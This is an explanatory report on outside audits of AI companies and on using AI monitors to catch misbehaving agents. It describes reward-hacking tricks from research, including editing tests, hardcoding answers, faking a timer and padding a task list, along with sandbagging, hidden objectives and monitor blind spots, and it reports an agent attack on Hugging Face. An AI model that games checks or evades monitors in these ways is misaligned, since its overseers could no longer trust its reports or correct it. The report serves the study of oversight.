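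The SEC can influence the PCAOB because it appoints the board's members and approves its budget. In January 2026 it named four new members to the five-member board, including a chairman who had retired from Ernst & Young (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Chairman Atkins expects new PCAOB members to bring board back*, 2026). The board's 2026 budget was 9.4 per cent lower than the year before. In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

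Kramer admits that the case for interference is speculative, and some facts count against a general collapse in standards. The inspections took place in 2025, before the new members arrived, so those members could have softened only the final reports. The inspectors also found fault with 66 per cent of the brokerage firm audits they examined that year (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). In November 2026 the board cancelled the registrations of 97 audit firms, its largest mass revocation ever (O'Bannon, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*, 2026). But none of this rules out leniency towards the four most influential firms.

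The deficiency rate cannot settle the question, because it falls if audits improve, if auditors keep better files or if inspectors become less demanding. *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (Ho, 2025) reports that the rate across all inspected firms rose from 29 per cent in 2020 to 46 per cent in 2023, but that rise might also have been due to either worse audits or stricter inspectors. In Gujarat, the researchers could measure the pollution itself. The nearest equivalent for company accounts is the number of companies that later have to correct them, but corrections can take years to appear and depend on somebody finding the error.

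Kramer suggests a quicker check, in which a company's audit committee could ask its auditor which findings in the draft inspection report were left out of the final one, and why. The law keeps draft reports secret from the public, but an audit firm may discuss them with its clients.

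## Outside auditors of AI companies

An American company with publicly traded shares must hire an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The companies that build the most advanced AI models, however, have mostly decided for themselves which outsiders may examine their safety work and how much those outsiders see. Pressure on them grew in 2026, when AI agents repeatedly acted outside their instructions. In one case, a runaway OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

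In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same. By December both companies had given outsiders access, but on quite different terms.

### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what advanced AI models can do and what risks they pose. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work at the company. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

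Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed, according to the terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August risk report under earlier terms that were weaker for METR. The reviewers saw only the risk report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it made no redactions.

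Anthropic does not pay METR. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). It is also not short of funds, having reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Unlike Andersen at Enron, METR therefore has no audit fee to protect, but it still has an incentive to protect its access, because Anthropic chose it and could choose someone else.

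Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism, but the objection about authority still stands.

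Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of that test. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also names as an evaluator, is a harder case because it earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Congress restricted this kind of side business for company auditors after the Enron scandal.

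### A verdict without the evidence

In November METR published a large study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

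Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, much more than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier would allow. The work had begun in August, before that announcement. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

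Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give the committee the full report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing methods that speed up AI research would worsen the risk METR was measuring. But it does not explain why nobody else can see the methods in confidence. Auditors of company accounts also keep their working papers secret, but the PCAOB can inspect them. No public body has that role here, and an elected committee that asked for the evidence did not get it.

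### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four outside assessors and gave each a different task:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
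- **Transluce** will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

The assessors give the fullest accounts of the terms. The table combines the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* with Apollo's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

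| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Duration | Continuing | Six weeks | Four months |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in set categories | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
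| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | No information from talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

OpenAI must also approve the staff whom Transluce sends. It covers Transluce's computing costs but does not otherwise pay it. Its protocols include a "responsible disclosure" period, which can delay publication. They also include cooling-off periods, presumably to stop assessors from moving straight into jobs at the company they have just assessed. This precaution is sensible, since many of Andersen's accountants went to work for Enron.

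The rule on employee conversations is partly justified, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. But it also lets OpenAI keep an important lead out of a report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can protect itself by saying publicly when this happens. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the group's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. Apollo had already used that right by 4 December, saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

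Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

Mowshowitz welcomes all four agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic, signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to partner with outside auditors or evaluators. The four agreements plausibly satisfy that promise, but it sets no minimum for the partner's access, so even a very limited arrangement would comply with its wording.

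### After a bad report

These assessors have only the first of tripartism's three powers, access to information, and they have it by contract. They do not take part in a regulator's negotiations with the company, and they cannot sue. They are not gatekeepers either, because neither company needs their consent to train or release a model. The group that Ayres and Braithwaite imagined would see whatever the regulator saw, and METR's staff at Anthropic probably see more than any regulator does. But tripartism would give the information to every member of the group, whereas these assessors must keep much of it from outsiders.

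An assessor with an alarming finding can therefore publish what the company allows and rely on public reaction. At OpenAI, Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. This is an advantage over the terms of the Anthropic study, provided that the committee acts, unlike Enron's audit committee, which heard Andersen's warnings without objecting.

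Criticism can still have an effect. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the case relied on a weak staff survey and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. However, those corrections required little of Anthropic, and METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion. Anthropic would have much more reason to resist a finding that delayed a profitable model.

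### What each level of access can reveal

Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguish three kinds of auditor access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, so the auditor can trace how it produced an answer or retrain it to bring out abilities it normally does not show. "Outside-the-box" access covers other evidence, such as training data, documents and the company's own test results.

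Black-box tests are good at showing that a model can do something and much worse at showing that it cannot. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested, so the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR needed background knowledge and some information from Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

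The timing of a test also matters. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but many evaluators have seen only a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also miss what a model does while the company uses it internally, and whether the company's monitors cover that use. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the embedded work, but the first two limits follow from what an outsider with a finished model can see.

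Auditors can also learn things from a company's documents that no test of its models would reveal. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, since the company also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but most readers would probably not have guessed that the figure was so close to two.

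An auditor who can question staff can learn more. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. But Anthropic chose the documents and knew the questions. Enron's officers had secret agreements that did not appear in the papers Andersen saw, and an AI company determined to deceive could hide evidence in the same way. An embedded team is more likely to notice such deception because it can search internal systems itself and talk to people the company did not select.

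The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed in January 2026 that auditors grade the assurance they provide on a four-level scale. The scale runs from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These grades would be useful because the public now hears both a six-week pilot and a continuing inspection called "embedded evaluation".

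### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City requires outside audits in a narrower field. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit results.

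The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish this ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 complies as fully as one with a ratio of 1. Other laws against discrimination still apply, which gives an employer with a low ratio a reason not to publish it.

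Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators search for the documents of 391 employers under New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that its managers give the score slightly less weight than the interview, treat itself as exempt and publish nothing. Outsiders cannot distinguish this employer from one that uses no software or one that ignores the law, a si​tuation the researchers call "null compliance".

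The city department responsible for enforcement did not tell them apart either. It relied mainly on complaints and had received only two, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The low number is not surprising, since job candidates will rarely complain about software that nobody has told them about. When the department reviewed 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

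In most of these cases the employer had never called in an auditor, so the auditors' independence hardly mattered. A law on AI companies could fail in the same way if it let each company decide whether its model was dangerous enough to need an audit.

### What the law requires of AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but lets developers do this themselves. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which asks them to use independent external evaluators as well. The code makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while the field is small, but a company could abuse it by not looking very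 hard. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access, including to source code.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 without an audit requirement. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report how far they used outside evaluators, but a developer that used none can comply by reporting that. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company that trains an equally capable model more efficiently may fall outside it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach to SB 53.

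Congress has not made outside evaluation compulsory. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying a model. Under the bill, the government would be the evaluator, so companies could not choose their own auditors, but the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

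White told the House of Commons committee that Amodei has also proposed legislation, including a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Such a limit requires an agreed way to measure that speed. METR's study is an early attempt to measure it at one company, but the public cannot see most of the evidence.

### Auditing the framework or its purpose

Where the law requires a company to follow its own safety framework, an auditor's obvious task is to check whether it did. Suppose the company promises in its framework to test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons before public release. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, that the model passed and that the release came afterwards. The company will get a clean report even if the test was too easy or its own staff had been using the model for months by then.

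The company can also rewrite the commitments it is audited against. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There may be good reasons for this, but an auditor checking compliance would have to approve the lower standard as readily as the higher one.

Checking compliance still has some value. A company may promise to run a test and then skip it when a launch is late, and an auditor can establish that with little dispute. Precise promises also help an auditor stand up to a client that has not prepared for the check, as precise accounting rules did in Nelson's survey.

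An auditor can instead ask whether the framework, and the evidence the company offers under it, give good reason to think its models are safe. METR did this in its May review. A compliance auditor would have noted that Anthropic had published a report containing evidence and a conclusion. METR judged that the evidence did not support the conclusion, which it accepted only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Transluce has a similar task at OpenAI, where it will examine whether the company's tests can detect deception rather than whether the models passed them.

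But an auditor who judges by purpose needs a way to recognise safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Australia's nursing-home inspectors could apply broad standards consistently partly because they could see how the residents lived. Nobody can yet observe the risk of losing control of an AI system in the same way, so two careful evaluators may interpret the same evidence differently. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the evidence in the November study.

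Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and develop better standards. The strongest reason to worry about redactions is that the methods are not yet settled. If they were, a trusted auditor's verdict might be enough, but for now outsiders need to see how the auditor reached it. AVERI would have auditors both verify a company's own claims and assess its practices against outside standards, but the second task depends on somebody first working out what those standards should be.

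### Licensed auditors and uninvited researchers

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the results it wants and licenses private bodies to oversee companies. Each company must buy oversight from one of these bodies. Private bodies can pay specialists more than a government can and change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law, and the government can revoke the licence of one that fails. Licensing would also end companies' current freedom to refuse to admit any outside auditor.

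If companies choose among licensed auditors, they can still choose a lenient one. TÜV Rheinland had government authorisation but did not look inside the implants it helped to certify. A licensing body would therefore need to do more than check qualifications. It could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, though this is difficult when few organisations have the skills and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Strict entry requirements might worsen that shortage and protect an incumbent from rivals. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a licensed body certified their models. Companies would then have had a reason to buy a certificate whether or not it made their models safer, much as they now gain credit for hiring compliance advisers.

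Uninvited researchers avoid the problem of selection because the company did not choose them. The company also cannot redact their findings, and the only access it can withdraw is an ordinary customer account. The threat of losing that account can still deter them, because many companies' terms of service forbid the kinds of probing that safety research requires. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing the flaws they find.

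The main objection is that somebody trying to extract instructions for a weapon may look the same as somebody testing whether the model will provide them. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, or reviewing suspensions afterwards. Vetted researchers would not be entirely uninvited, but the company would no longer choose them. Companies may also fear that published attacks will be copied before they can fix the flaw. Computer security researchers have long handled this problem by agreeing to delay publication.

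The protection seems worth giving, since it would burden companies little and the students who examined New York's employers showed how much people without special access can find. It would not replace an embedded team, because uninvited researchers can test only what a company offers to the public. They could not have tested the model that attacked Hugging Face, which was still in development.

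## AI systems as monitors of other AI systems

OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its internal coding agents over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No team of people could have read them all, so the company used AI models. Such monitors are fast and cheap, but their usefulness still depends on what information they can access and what they are instructed to assess.

### How an AI monitor works

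Most AI monitors are ordinary language models with special instructions. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the monitor received a description of the agent's task, a record of the run, and an instruction to look for signs that the agent was also doing something else. It rated the likelihood of this from 0 to 1. The researchers then set the alarm threshold so that the monitor would flag 5 per cent of innocent runs.

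Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to write a function that checks whether a given whole number is prime, and supplies tests for 2, 7, 9, 11 and 15. The agent writes a function that answers "prime" for 2, 7 and 11 and "not prime" for everything else. The function passes all five tests but is wrong about 3, 5 and every prime above 11.

| What the monitor receives | What it could find |
|---|---|
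| Test results | Five passes out of five |
| The finished code | A list of three numbers and no calculation |
| The agent's actions | The agent opened the test file just before writing the list |
| The agent's written reasoning | Perhaps a remark that only five numbers matter |
| The agent's internal activity | Perhaps a pattern that also appeared when it cheated before |

The test results alone cannot reveal the problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) likewise defines reward hacking by how the agent obtained its score, so a monitor can judge it only by examining the run. But a fuller record does not help if the monitor's instructions are too narrow. A monitor told to confirm that the tests pass and that the agent did not alter them would approve the prime-number function even after reading every line. One told to decide whether the function does what the developer wanted should object.

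A monitor can also examine a language model's internal activity, which consists of large arrays of numbers. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) compares a probe with a language model that reads an agent's written reasoning, to see which better detects answers that the agent chose because of a hint in the question.

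Someone has to act on a monitor's alerts. At OpenAI, safety and security staff reviewed them after the agent had acted. The company hopes that faster monitors could eventually check actions beforehand, which would make the monitors more like gatekeepers.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

To measure how well monitors detect cheating, researchers need known cases of cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created such cases by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In some tasks they changed one expected answer, so that code might have to report that 7 is not prime in order to pass. In others they kept the correct test and added a second one that contradicted it. They told the agents to follow the instructions, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that was wrong. An agent that passed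 must therefore have broken the instructions.

| | Short programming puzzles | Repairs to real software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 cheated, one wrong test | 2.9% | 76% |
| GPT-5 cheated, two contradictory tests | 1% | 54% |
| Cheating that AI monitors caught | 86–89% | 42–65% |

The agents cheated in several ways. Some edited the tests. Others recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass, or counted how many times the test had called the function and gave a different answer the second time. One wrote an object that registered as equal to any text it was compared with.

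Both monitors were Anthropic models. On the repairs, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 per cent of the cheating and the more capable Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 per cent. One case that Opus 4 missed involved Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The task was to stop using an outdated name for a database setting, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent gave the outdated name priority and said this preserved "backward compatibility", meaning older programs would still work. Opus 4 accepted the explanation, although the change contradicted the task. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

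"Cheating" may be too strong a word for some of these results. With looser instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the puzzles with contradictory tests, compared with 1 per cent when told to stop and report. The loosest version told agents both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. They could not do both, so an agent that chose the tests was still following one of its two instructions. On the repairs, letting agents hand a faulty task to a human reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent. Clearer instructions and the option to hand over faulty tasks may prevent more of this conduct than a monitor that catches half of it.

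Newer models still take shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57 per cent of runs across seven agents, and in 50 per cent of GPT-5.4's. But two AI judges decided what counted as hacking, and one of them was GPT-5.4. If the judges missed as much hacking as the *ImpossibleBench* monitors did, the true rates would be higher.

### Newer monitors

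Monitors now do well on many collections of known cheating. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as monitors on about 5,000 examples from six public datasets. The best monitor gave a randomly chosen case of cheating a higher score than a randomly chosen clean example 96.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two of the six classified more than 93 per cent of the examples correctly, while the weakest wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the clean ones.

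The monitors did worse on long runs in which agents used tools over many steps, the kind of work that most needs a monitor. On the two datasets containing such runs, the four strongest monitors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate, and the share of hacking they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. Length may not be the only reason, because these datasets also differed in their tasks and in how people labelled them.

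Training a monitor on examples of hacking can itself produce formal compliance. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on free-form examples, and it scored 0.997 on new examples of the same kind. On multiple-choice examples it scored 0.445, worse than guessing and worse than before the training. It had presumably learned features of the training data more than what hacking is.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four AI judges on 1,577 coding runs. The judges caught between 67 and 87 per cent of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged between 3.5 and 11 per cent of the clean runs. The best judge, Kimi K2.5, caught 87 per cent of the hacking and wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent of the clean runs.

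AI monitors sometimes miss conduct that a human programmer would find blatant. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes an agent that had to make a program faster. The agent altered the scoring program's clock so that each run seemed to take a thousandth of its real time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the agent's work a suspicion score of zero and stated that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

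### Cheating or just failing

A high score with little real progress can result from cheating or from honest mistakes, and mistakes are far more common. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested whether monitors can tell the two apart. An agent had to match orders against delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or marking orders complete without evidence.

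The agent used one of these tricks in 14 of 60 runs and failed without cheating in 35. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of the 14 and wrongly flagged 1 of the 35. A smaller model with the same instructions and evidence caught only 4. With different instructions, the smaller model caught 13 but also wrongly flagged 20 of the 35. These figures are rough because there were only 14 cases of cheating.

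Kezendirane also tried a trick that the instructions did not mention. If an agent has finished two of its four orders, its score is 50 per cent. It can add four easy orders that nobody asked for, complete them, and raise the score to 75 per cent (six out of eight) without making progress on the task. Gemini flagged none of the 25 new runs that used this trick. It usually described the extra orders correctly, but called the run an unfinished task. This happened even when the instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without real progress. The smaller model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened, so a person checking those alarms might have dismissed them.

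Gemini's mistake resembles that of the auditors who saw how a client had structured a deal but would not argue substance over form. The mistake may be common. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that monitors tended to treat sham solutions as mere engineering deficiencies, and that more pointed instructions did not change this.

A simple program that looked for the two listed tricks caught all 14 cases, with one false alarm. So the AI monitor was least useful against tricks already described, and it failed to flag the unfamiliar one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, though, and a stronger one might have recognized that trick.

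### What written reasoning adds

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that can read it may learn why the agent did something. In METR's 2026 experiment, agents had to complete a side task without alerting the monitor. Monitors caught GPT-5 in 52 per cent of successful attempts on average when they could not see its reasoning, and in 80 per cent when they could. Access made less difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its reasoning was available only as a summary, but monitors also caught it very often without seeing its reasoning, which left less room for improvement.

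Seeing a model's reasoning helps a monitor more when the misconduct leaves few other traces. In METR's tests on the MALT data, the best monitors caught 87 per cent of reward hacking and 78 per cent of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Hiding the reasoning made little difference to the detection of reward hacking, because it usually shows in the code. It did reduce the detection of sandbagging, which may look exactly like the work of a weaker model. METR had few examples of naturally occurring reward hacking with visible reasoning, and it had prompted the models to sandbag, so real cases may be subtler.

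Quan and colleagues tested the same question with three monitors. The table uses their measure, on which guessing scores 0.5. They tested the first two monitors on the same 800 examples and the third on about 5,000.

| Monitor | Full record | Without reasoning | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Flash | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.779 | 0.849 | 0.655 |

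All three monitors did badly with the reasoning alone. The smallest did better without it, possibly because the reasoning made the record longer or made a bad solution sound sensible. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a monitor will do better with more material.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied models that had received misleading hints. A monitor that read only their answers would have missed 55 per cent of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. In 12 per cent of the cases where the hint had an effect, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets two conditions for relying on written reasoning: a person must be able to follow it, and it must contain all the reasoning the model needed for its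 answer. Training a model against a monitor can also teach the model to hide its conduct instead of changing it.

### Why most alarms may be false

A monitor with impressive test results can still be wrong most of the time that it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of bad actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable ones, and that 1 action in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 actions:

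| | Bad | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, about 4 per cent, are correct. A reviewer would read about 23 alarms for each bad action found, and might well start dismissing them out of habit. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag no more than about 1 in 1,100 acceptable actions. None of the monitors above came close to that rate in its published tests. Kimi K2.5 had a catch rate of 87 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent, so less than 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

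The share of alarms that are correct depends mainly on how common bad actions are. If 57 per cent of runs involved hacking, as in *BAITBENCH*, 98 per cent of the alarms from the monitor in the table would be correct. Benchmarks usually contain a large share of cheating because researchers need enough examples to study, so a monitor's record on them will look much better than its record in ordinary use.

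A developer can send every flagged action to a second monitor. If that monitor has the same error rates as the first but makes unrelated errors, it will confirm 81 of the 90 bad actions and only 40 of the 1,998 acceptable ones. Two thirds of the remaining alarms will then be correct, but the pair will catch 81 per cent of all bad actions instead of 90. If both monitors make the same mistakes, the second will confirm nearly every alarm and add very little. According to a reply in the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, apparently from the team responsible, OpenAI checks each run with several different monitors, including older models.

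The other choice is a stricter threshold, which means missing more. METR chose its 5 per cent false-alarm rate because its researchers had time to review roughly that many false alarms, so the share of hacking it caught depended partly on staff hours. OpenAI's monitoring produced only about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. A monitor that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of even ten million runs would have produced 200,000 alerts.

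This low number could mean that serious misconduct was rare, or that the monitor missed much of it. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is some evidence that it didn't miss much. But this check only covers conduct that employees noticed.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Some faults do not show up in any single run, so a monitor has to investigate the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could do this. Developers often train a model using a second one, called a reward model, which scores its answers in place of a human judge. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit quirks in reward models and to hide that it was doing so.

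Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt this model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using the same fictional documents about 52 quirks. According to these documents, reward models favoured features such as chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations, so the model added them where nobody wanted them. Its real objective was a high score, whether or not the answer served the user, which makes it an example of formal compliance.

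Four human teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team that has learned the objective cannot repeat the test.

AI agents can repeat the search as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could question the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, but pooling findings from many parallel attempts raised the rate to 42 per cent. The tools for searching training data and examining internal activity were key to its success, and outsiders who can only chat with a model lack them. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have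 inflated its success rate.

In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in each of 56 models, and trained the models not to admit it. The investigating agent could make ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary questioning and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. On the type of model hardest to audit, its success rate averaged 22 per cent across all the tools.

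The best tools in this test used another AI model to generate many varied prompts, rather than examining the tested models' internal activity. This does not contradict Anthropic's earlier result, because *AuditBench* did not include a search of the training data, and its models hid different things.

One model responded only with praise to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor who did not mention Anthropic would have seen nothing wrong, and an AI agent auditing the model rarely found the behaviour through ordinary questioning. When the agent used a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts.

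In other cases the agent had the evidence and misread it. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery even though summaries of test conversations described it directly. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that many others have since surpassed, so current agents would probably do better.

### When nobody knows the right answer

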